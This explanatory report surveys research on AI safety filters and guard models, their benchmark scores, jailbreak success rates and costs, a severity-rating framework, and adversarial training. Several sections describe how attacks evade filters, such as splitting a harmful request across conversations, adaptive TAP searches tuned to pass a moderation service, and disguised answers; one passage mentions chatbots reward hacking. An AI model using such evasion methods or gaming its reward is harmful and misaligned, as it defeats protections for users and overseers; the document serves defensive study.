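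The prompt and answer labels agreed only 50.46% of the time, mostly because models gave safe answers to prompts labeled malicious. Some prompts were labeled malicious because they contained a hidden instruction, not because they asked for anything harmful, so the figure exaggerates the gap. The answers also varied by model. Of the prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models but only 18 got one from all seven, so a filter that reads only the prompt cannot predict which model will comply.

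Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on requests and answers together, and tested them with and without the answers. When they saw only the request, four of the classifiers flagged more safe exchanges than harmful ones. With the answer as well, 58% to 64% of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, improved most. Its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.052, barely better than chance, to 0.885. The test design may explain part of that improvement, because the classifiers were trained on complete exchanges and so had no practice judging requests alone.

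The study didn't include a classifier that read only answers, so it doesn't show how much it helps to read the request too, which is what matters for catching disguised answers.

Giving a classifier both the request and the answer also doesn't guarantee that it will use both. As *HaloGuard 2.0* points out, nearly every harmful answer in typical training data is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging only the request. It would then work like an input classifier but take more compute, and it would block a model's safe answer to a suspicious request.

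One way to check is to pair the same request with different answers. Pramod and colleagues did something similar by making 1,644 copies of their harmful transcripts and changing each copy so that the agent refused to continue. Each copy is identical to the original up to the refusal, so a monitor can tell them apart only by reading what the agent did next. A complementary test for disguise would keep the answer the same and change the request, as in the example of the 1,000 identical answers.

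### What the exchange doesn't contain

Glukhov and colleagues describe an attacker who splits a harmful request into harmless parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation, and combines the answers without the model's help. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time finds nothing harmful in either the questions or the answers.

The user's purpose may also be missing from what the filter checks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes a case in which the same kind of help with code could be used to repair the code or to look for a way to attack it.

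Filters that read both the request and the answer also have a theoretical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for any language model, another could exist whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. This holds even if such a filter runs for longer than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and it relies on the common cryptographic assumption that they can't be solved faster. The harm in an answer can then depend on something the filter doesn't have time to work out.

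The proof uses an artificial model, designed to produce such answers, and an artificial definition of harm. The result therefore rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show how often a good exchange classifier would fail on the models people use.

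## How well do current filters hold up when they are tested?

How well filters hold up depends heavily on which texts they are tested on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from published data sets but only 33.8% on the 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study.

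### Public prompts and new ones

The ten models are publicly available and have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Of the prompts, 935 were harmful and 510 were harmless. Most of the harmful prompts came from public collections, including jailbreaks people had used in 2022 and 2023, and these tended to ask openly for something harmful. The new prompts put such requests in a plausible professional setting, such as research or office work.

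The 57-point drop in Qwen3Guard's score is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for its overall score and about 8 for its score on the 145 prompts, so its true score on prompts like these is probably between 26% and 42%.

For some of the other models, however, most of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public set contained 500 harmless chat messages, which most of the models passed correctly, while all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of all harmless prompts and caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. A filter with exactly those rates everywhere would score

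(0.973 × 500 + 0.218 × 800) / 1,300 ≈ 51%

on the public set, and

(0.973 × 10 + 0.218 × 135) / 145 ≈ 27%

on the new one. Llama Guard's actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so it was hardly any worse at recognising the new harmful prompts than the old ones.

The last two columns of this table show the share of harmful prompts each model caught, calculated from Young's totals. They are ranges because a model may have classified anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts correctly.

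| Guard model | Score, public set | Score, new set | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Their training data may have included the public prompts, letting them partly memorise the answers. They may instead have learned the typical style of public jailbreaks without having seen these ones, or the new prompts may be harder. Young thinks contamination of the training data is possible but says the results can't prove it. Researchers could test for memorisation by writing new prompts that are as direct as the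 public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, memorisation couldn't be the reason for its earlier success.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt that Young gives as an example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving away access). Any course on office security would cover that, so a filter may be right to let the question through. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows only that they applied the same standard.

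### Smaller models that scored higher

The smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 scored higher than the larger ones, contrary to what Young expected. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Young suggests that small models may have less capacity to memorise familiar prompts and so generalise better.

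A simpler explanation for Llama Guard's results may be that the small version flags more prompts of every kind. It caught 58% of the harmful prompts, while the large version caught 22%, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% for the large version. If the large version's threshold were lowered until it wrongly flagged as many harmless prompts, it might catch more than 58% of the harmful ones.

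Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly two thirds of the prompts were harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 64.7%, higher than seven of the ten models, and 93% on the new prompts.

The two ShieldGemma models made similar numbers of mistakes on harmless prompts, so the threshold is less likely to explain the 7.7-point gap between their scores. But the smaller model's score ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded the instructions that came with each prompt, which is a much wider range than the gap between the two models.

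A guard model can also fail to give a verdict. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. For the remaining 37.6%, it apparently gave a reply that Young's software couldn't read as either "harmful" or "safe". Sometimes it answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, and a guard model from Nvidia did the same. The product around the filter determines whether a prompt without a verdict gets through. A product that blocks all such prompts would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful ones, but it would also have blocked about a third of the harmless ones.

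### Jailbreaks against a whole system

Young tested filters on their own, and most research on jailbreaks attacks language models that have no filter. Xin and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, tested filters and language models together. They collected 417 harmful requests from five benchmarks, leaving out near-duplicates, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They then tried ten published kinds of jailbreak on seven language models and ran six filters on the prompts, and in most cases on the answers too. GPT-4 judged whether an answer had achieved the harmful goal.

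One of the jailbreaks, TAP, uses a language model to keep revising a prompt until the target complies. Without a filter, it succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table's last column shows how often it both succeeded and got past each filter's check of the prompt. The other columns show how each filter judged ordinary requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | TAP worked and passed the input check |
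|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 12% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 71% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 1% |

Studies of unfiltered models can greatly overstate how often attacks would succeed against filtered ones. An attack program that only has to get the model to comply need not disguise its request, so a filter can often recognise it.

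Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried. But one of the filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request, so the same conclusion would hold for any jailbreak. The result for o3 is better evidence, though o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample. The harmless requests, such as one for a poem about the Holocaust, were deliberately close to forbidden topics, so the filters would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

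The study also reports a "pass rate", the share of attack prompts that a filter missed both in the request and in the answer. This can be higher than the attacker's success rate because it includes prompts that the model refused. One attack on Llama 2 had a pass rate of 81% with OpenAI's service, but it had worked on the unfiltered model only 19% of the time, so at most 19% of attempts can have both passed the filter and worked on the model. A few of the published figures are also impossible, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. In one test, PromptGuard supposedly detected every prompt and still let 57% through.

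### When the attack takes the filter into account

Nobody had adapted these attacks to the filter. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it stopped revising a prompt only when the model's answer was harmful and had also passed OpenAI's moderation service. With the filter in place, the ordinary version succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted version 88.3%. Without a filter, the rate was 97.6%.

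The adaptive attack needed an average of 3.42 rounds of revision, up from 2.03. Xin and colleagues regard this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking harder. They do, but about 1.4 extra rounds is little added work for triple the success rate. The test used only one of the six filters, not the best one, and the model it protected was easy to jailbreak. A stricter filter might have held up better, but the study doesn't include an adaptive attack on o3.

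The choice of attacks affects test results even when nobody adapts the attacks to the target. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the non-profit tested four leading models with their safeguards in place. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks.

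### Reading an attack success rate

Researchers use different denominators to calculate attack success rates. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 50 questions. The model gives a harmful answer 400 times, and the filter blocks 380 of those answers. The 20 that get through are 2% of attempts but 5% of the harmful answers. If each belongs to a different question, the attacker has got an answer to 40% of the questions. All three figures are correct, so a developer could publish 2% and a critic 40% from the same test.

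An attack's success rate also needs a baseline. If a model already complies with 15% of harmful requests when someone asks plainly, an attack with a 20% success rate has added little. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends testing each request with and without the attack. It also recommends trying several versions of each attack and recording how the testers chose them, because one kind of attack can take many forms.

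Results also depend on the judge, since a lenient one may count a rambling answer as a success, as the experiments on transfer showed. Even with a good judge, testers have to decide how much harm is enough. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic set its threshold at six of eight questions in its tests of exchange classifiers. That is exactly three quarters, so an attack that only just met Anthropic's threshold would not be universal by FAR.AI's rule.

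Measuring a filter's refusal rate requires realistic traffic. In the CISPA study, 94% of the requests that Llama Guard flagged were harmful, but half of the requests in that test were harmful. Suppose a chatbot handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and Llama Guard again flags 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. It would flag 96 harmful requests and about 60,000 harmless ones, so less than 0.2% of the flagged requests would be harmful. Most of the filters in these two studies might miss far more harmful requests if they were held to the 0.1% refusal rate that Anthropic used in its comparison.

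Developers sometimes accept more refusals on purpose. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model, but part of the protection may come from those extra refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how reliably models refuse harmful requests with how reliably they answer harmless ones, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

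### What repeated attempts do to a small miss rate

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter could miss no more than about one attempt in 2,000.

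Published rates of successful attacks don't all cover the same number of attempts, so comparing them directly can be very misleading. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt. In late 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With 15 independent attempts, those rates would rise to 59% and 19%. For prompt injection, the tracker's figures cover 15 attacks, and the best model's rate was 2.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

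Real attempts are not independent, though. A filter that always gives the same text the same score will block that text every time if it blocks it once. Different prompts built on the same idea also tend to fail together. Suppose 90% of harmful requests never get past a filter, while the other 10% get through one time in ten. The average miss rate is still 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a single request will almost certainly succeed if the request is in that 10% and will never succeed otherwise, so the overall chance of success is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if attempts were independent.

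Checking both prompts and answers may add little protection, because the two checks can miss the same attacks. When Xin and colleagues used the TAP attack on Mistral 7B, OpenAI's moderation service missed 29% of the prompts and 66% of the answers. 28% of attempts passed both checks, compared with the 19% expected if the misses had been independent, so checking the answers caught almost none of the attempts that the prompt check had missed.

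The formula gives too low a figure if the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, because the hundredth try then has a better chance than the first. But a company that suspends accounts after several blocked requests may never allow a hundredth try. So the 63% is neither an upper nor a lower limit. It mainly shows why a miss rate that sounds small may be too high when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

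FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it puts the cost for those models above $14,200. Zero successes in 1,500 attempts still leaves some doubt, because a true success rate of 0.2% would produce that result about 5% of the time if the attempts were independent. The search also covered only attacks built from techniques that were already public, which is why FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

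### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

None of these figures measures what an attacker gains. A jailbreak that works half the time may produce only information that a search engine would find, while one that works once in a thousand attempts may give a novice the abilities of an expert.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for rating this. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3:

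| Factor | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
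| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the jailbreak's severity, and the two kinds of ease make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum models the scheme on CVSS, the standard way of scoring software vulnerabilities. The scheme is still a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

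Two jailbreaks that each work 5% of the time can differ in how serious they are, which a success rate alone doesn't show. Under the framework, a jailbreak that helps only with something attackers can already buy would score 0 for capability gain. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 also considers output quality, and gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to sort its few useful outputs from many useless ones. This accounts for the accuracy that answers can lose when they are disguised.

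A jailbreak's rating can fall over time because capability gain is relative to what attackers already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

The moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but ratings could fall under it even as the total help available to attackers grows. If one company's model has weak safeguards, attackers can already use that model, so a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model adds little and gets a low rating. FAR.AI found such differences in safeguards between companies and warns that attackers can move to whichever model complies.

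The scores also leave room for disagreement, since someone has to decide what counts as an existing tool or a novice. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetable for fixing them. With a common scale, a researcher and a company could at least identify which of the four scores they disagree about.

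## How does adversarial training work, and how far does its protection reach?

One way to improve a filter that misjudges reworded texts is adversarial training, which adds such texts to the filter's training data with the correct labels. This reliably helps against the attacks used in training, so researchers mostly study how much it helps against other attacks and how much accuracy the filter loses on ordinary texts.

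### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on its training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss the model would have if someone first altered each example in the most damaging way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

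min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an example, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The max is the greatest loss that any change in S can cause, E averages this loss over the training data, and the min means that training seeks the weights that make the average as small as possible.

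Each round of adversarial training starts with an attack, in which a program searches for the most damaging allowed change to each example in a batch. For images, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss and, after each step, moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. The program then computes the loss on the altered examples, using their original labels, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower it. The next attack targets the updated model.

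The last step changes the weights, which can also change which alteration is the worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that moving the weights in the direction computed at the worst alteration still lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in the experiments the loss on attacked examples fell steadily anyway.

If the loss is low for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed. But the search may miss the worst change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. This is good evidence that the search is reliable, but it doesn't rule out a rare, worse change that the gradient doesn't lead to.

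Their adversarially trained network still read 89.3% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was only 45.8%. Networks trained on large one-step changes learned to recognise only that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to the stronger search. Very small networks gave the same answer for every picture.

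### Which clues a linear filter keeps

For a linear filter, the worst change needs no search. Call the distance by which a score is on the correct side of the threshold its margin. If an attacker can shift each input number by ε, the worst shift reduces the margin to

margin − ε·Σ|w|

where Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of a linear model is the same as ordinary training with this reduced margin.

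The toy filter has 1,000 weights of size 0.02, so Σ|w| is 20, and a shift of 0.1 again lowers a harmful input's score from 1.5 to −0.5. The usual loss for such a filter, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.20 to 0.97 on that input.

Halving every weight would reduce the cost of the shift from 2 to 1, but it would also halve the margin to 0.75. The worst case would be −0.25, and the filter would still miss the altered input. What helps is to keep some weights and drop others. Suppose the filter's constant is zero. In harmful inputs, 100 of the numbers carry strong evidence and average 0.21 in the direction of their weights, while the other 900 carry weak evidence and average 0.06. The average score is then

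100 × 0.02 × 0.21 + 900 × 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.42 + 1.08 = 1.5

A shift of 0.1 reduces the strong numbers to 0.11 but turns the weak ones into −0.04, which counts as evidence that the input is harmless. In the worst case, any weight on a weak number does more harm than good, so training moves those 900 weights to zero. Σ|w| falls to 2 and the margin is 0.42. The shift subtracts 0.2 from that margin, leaving 0.22, so the filter blocks the altered input.

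Developers often discourage large weights anyway, by adding a multiple of Σ|w| to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training is milder because it subtracts this term from the margin instead, so the term adds little to the loss once the filter is confident. For example, lowering a margin of 1.5 by 2 adds 0.77 to the loss, while lowering a margin of 5 by 2 adds only 0.04.

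### What replaces small pixel changes in text

With text, someone has to decide which changes belong in S. Researchers have used several kinds:

| Change | How a program makes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | Inserts, deletes, swaps or repeats characters and words | Typing errors and crude disguises |
| Guided swaps | Replaces words or parts of words, choosing replacements by the model's gradient or by what a language model finds plausible | Wording to which the model is unusually sensitive |
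| Embedding changes | Shifts the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model | Many small changes at once, including some that no real text could cause |
| Inserted passages | Adds a sentence and leaves the rest alone | Irrelevant or misleading additions |
| Paraphrases | Has a language model reword the text | Fluent rewording with the same meaning |

Changing embeddings is the closest counterpart to changing pixels, because the program can follow the gradient instead of testing words one by one. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) acknowledges that the changed embeddings may not match any possible text, but proposes that training on them is still useful. It also tries paraphrases from a language model, which are slower to produce but are texts that someone could send.

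### Protection against similar attacks

According to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), adversarial training mostly protects a model only against the attacks it was trained on. A test on a spam filter for text messages suggests that the protection also extends to similar attacks. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the filter on all nine kinds of change in their study. They trained another on only two, both of which insert characters, and held out the other seven.

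On five of these, which edit letters or words in other ways, the second version caught almost as much spam as the first, with a gap of at most 2.3 percentage points. But the filter already caught between 94% and 97% of such messages before any adversarial training, so there was little to gain. The gap was largest for changes in spacing, where the detection rate was 94.1% without adversarial training, 96.4% after training on two kinds of change and 98.7% after training on all nine. Training on two kinds therefore achieved half the improvement of training on all nine.

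The hardest held-out attack replaced letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets. Limited training raised the detection rate from 41.3% to 79.7%, compared with 99.5% for the filter that had trained on this attack. Protection therefore partly carried over, but about one message in five still got through.

The protection can even depend on where an attack changes the text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers for spam, film reviews and other tasks against suffix attacks, which add text to the end of an input. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attempts, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

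This training also protected the classifiers against a weaker search method that they had not encountered. It protected them less when the researchers moved the meaningless string away from the end of the text, although a person would regard this as the same trick. Large models kept most of their protection when the string was 90% of the way through the text, while small ones lost much of theirs. No model was reliably protected when the string was at the beginning.

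### Training three kinds of scoring model

The most detailed comparison of training methods, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), covers three kinds of models that rank texts instead of blocking them. A retriever scores every passage in a large collection for its relevance to a search query. A reranker then rescores the most promising passages more carefully. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

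Like a filter, each of these models gives a text a score that an attacker wants to change. Success is easier to define than with a filter, because nobody has to decide what is harmful. An attack that edits a text succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to the top of the results or makes a worse answer outscore a better one. An attack that inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text succeeds if it raises the score at all, since such a sentence should never improve the text.

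For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

c · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) is the score of the altered text, and c sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 3.0 and the altered text scores 3.4, the penalty is 0.16c. If the altered text scores the same or lower, the penalty is zero. A safety filter would need a penalty in the opposite direction, applied whenever an altered harmful text scores lower than its original.

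For embedding changes, the program moves the embedding one step in the direction that most increases the ordinary loss, and training reduces the loss both with and without that step. For paraphrases, training penalises any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase, whether the paraphrase scores higher or lower.

To test the models, Tamber and colleagues used a program that edited each text up to 512 times in succession. At every step it tried 256 candidates and kept the best 16. This table shows the attack success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters after training at medium strength. The numbers in brackets are the average number of edits, counting failed attacks as 512.

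| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
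| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The first three columns are based on 300 answers to 100 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The larger differences show that training on simple edits also helped against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa. None of the training methods targeted swaps suggested by a language model, and attacks using these swaps still succeeded at least 96% of the time, although they needed more swaps.

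Some of those successes may not be errors. A program that keeps choosing plausible words to raise a passage's relevance score may make the passage relevant to the query, but the study treats every edited passage as irrelevant because the original was.

Training on edits gave poor protection against inserted sentences, especially for rerankers. Without adversarial training, an inserted sentence raised a reranker's score 21.1% of the time. This fell to 0.20% after training on inserted sentences, but was 23.0% after training on simple edits. Training on inserted sentences also made rerankers slightly easier to fool with gradient-guided swaps, which then succeeded every time and needed 52 edits instead of 62. But the same training helped protect the reward model against edits, more than training on embedding changes did.

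### Combining methods

Tamber and colleagues also trained models on four of the five methods together. They left out paraphrases, which had helped little by themselves. The results for retrievers and rerankers were:

| Model and training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, none | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 4.31% |
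| Retriever, combined | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 10.4% | 1.28% |
| Reranker, none | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

In the last column, the attacker copies the user's query into an irrelevant passage.

At medium strength, the combination gave the broadest protection. But the strength of training could matter more than its variety. Against a reward model trained at the highest strength on gradient-guided swaps alone, simple edits succeeded 30.3% of the time, gradient-guided swaps 42.0% and a language model's swaps 89.7%. All three rates are lower than for the medium-strength combination, which was better only against inserted sentences. The two models scored almost the same on ordinary texts. A combination at the highest strength might protect better than either.

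A reward model also faces an adaptive attack during normal use. Training rewards the chatbot for high scores, so it may drift towards answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different reward models and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to compare their answers to 1,774 prompts. Gemini chose the copy trained with the medium-strength combined reward model 46.3% of the time and the copy trained with the untreated reward model 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. When a stronger penalty kept both copies closer to their starting point, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

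The chatbots with adversarially trained reward models also drifted less from the original Llama. Both results are consistent with less reward hacking, but the gain is small, and the judge is a language model that may share some of the reward models' mistakes. Asking people to rate the answers with the highest rewards would test for reward hacking more directly.

### How a weak test flatters a defence

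Success rates above 60% after training may look like failure. Tamber and colleagues argue that such figures partly reflect how hard they attacked, and show what a weaker test would have found. They used simple edits against a retriever trained on simple edits at the highest strength:

| Versions tried per text | Untrained retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
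| Up to 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

In the smaller search, training stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. With 16 times as many tries, it stopped about one in five, so a researcher who ran only the smaller search would overestimate the protection.

The smaller search is still informative about a deployed filter that limits queries, since few attackers could send it 131,072 versions of one text. But the query limit doesn't apply to an attacker who has the filter's weights or a good surrogate model.

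Howe and colleagues compared attack and defense by the computing power each used. Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack, even against adversarially trained models. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same 2% success rate. This gave the attacker the advantage, but it shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend.

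Without adversarial training, larger models are not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues found a model with 6.7 billion parameters easier to attack than one with 124 million. Tamber and colleagues tested three strong reward models from one family, and simple edits succeeded 86.0% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 57.3% at 3 billion and 84.0% at 8 billion.

### A filter for a story generator

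In an earlier experiment, people rather than programs attacked a filter that checked a language model's output. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes this project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The filter, a classifier with 304 million parameters, checked all four and was meant to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. If the filter rejected the sentence, the language model generated another. The researchers wanted a filter that would never miss an injury, as practice for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

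The first version learned from 166,210 story excerpts labelled by contractors. Three rounds of attacks followed:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts by hand, trying to describe an injury that the filter would rate as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, which added 12,514 excerpts.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

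These figures include excerpts that other contractors later labelled harmless. After each round, the researchers replaced ordinary excerpts in the training data with an equal number of new ones and trained a new filter, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

They measured progress by how long a contractor needed, on average, to find an injury that the filter missed:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
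|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The time roughly doubled either way, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes). The failures also became milder. One that the first filter missed implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a sample from the last filter only hinted that someone's father had died. Attacks on the last filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not fixed, rather than new ones that training had created.

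Doubling the time needed to find a failure fell far short of the project's aim. In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would still find about 18 failures, down from 37. Contractors also tended to write borderline cases, while the researchers used other tactics and found failures that involved direct, serious injuries. The last filter may therefore have learned mainly to recognise the kinds of cases the contractors wrote. Testing it against people who had never worked on the training data would help show whether it did.

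The training had no visible effect on ordinary story excerpts. In a test set of about 100,000 excerpts with 2,447 injuries, each of the four versions missed two or three injuries, too few misses to tell whether any version was better. At that rate, 20 to 30 injuries would get through in every million excerpts.

Even this low miss rate depended on a threshold that few products could use. The filters rejected any sentence they rated more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Readers didn't find the resulting stories noticeably worse, because the generator could write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

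### What it costs on ordinary inputs

The linear filter shows why adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. The 900 weak numbers that it learned to ignore contained useful evidence. Suppose each of the 1,000 numbers varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless inputs are the mirror image of harmful ones. The error rates are then:

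| Filter | Ordinary inputs | After the worst shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 1,000 numbers | 0.9% | 79% |
| Uses only the 100 strong numbers | 1.8% | 14% |

The second filter makes twice as many mistakes on ordinary inputs but performs far better under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same argument about weak clues in general. These clues, called "non-robust features", may also explain why attacks transfer.

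Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of such photographs correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Newer models have the same problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and reports accuracies between 50% and 84% on ordinary photographs, against a reference of about 94%. It also finds a substantial loss when it compares networks of the same design.

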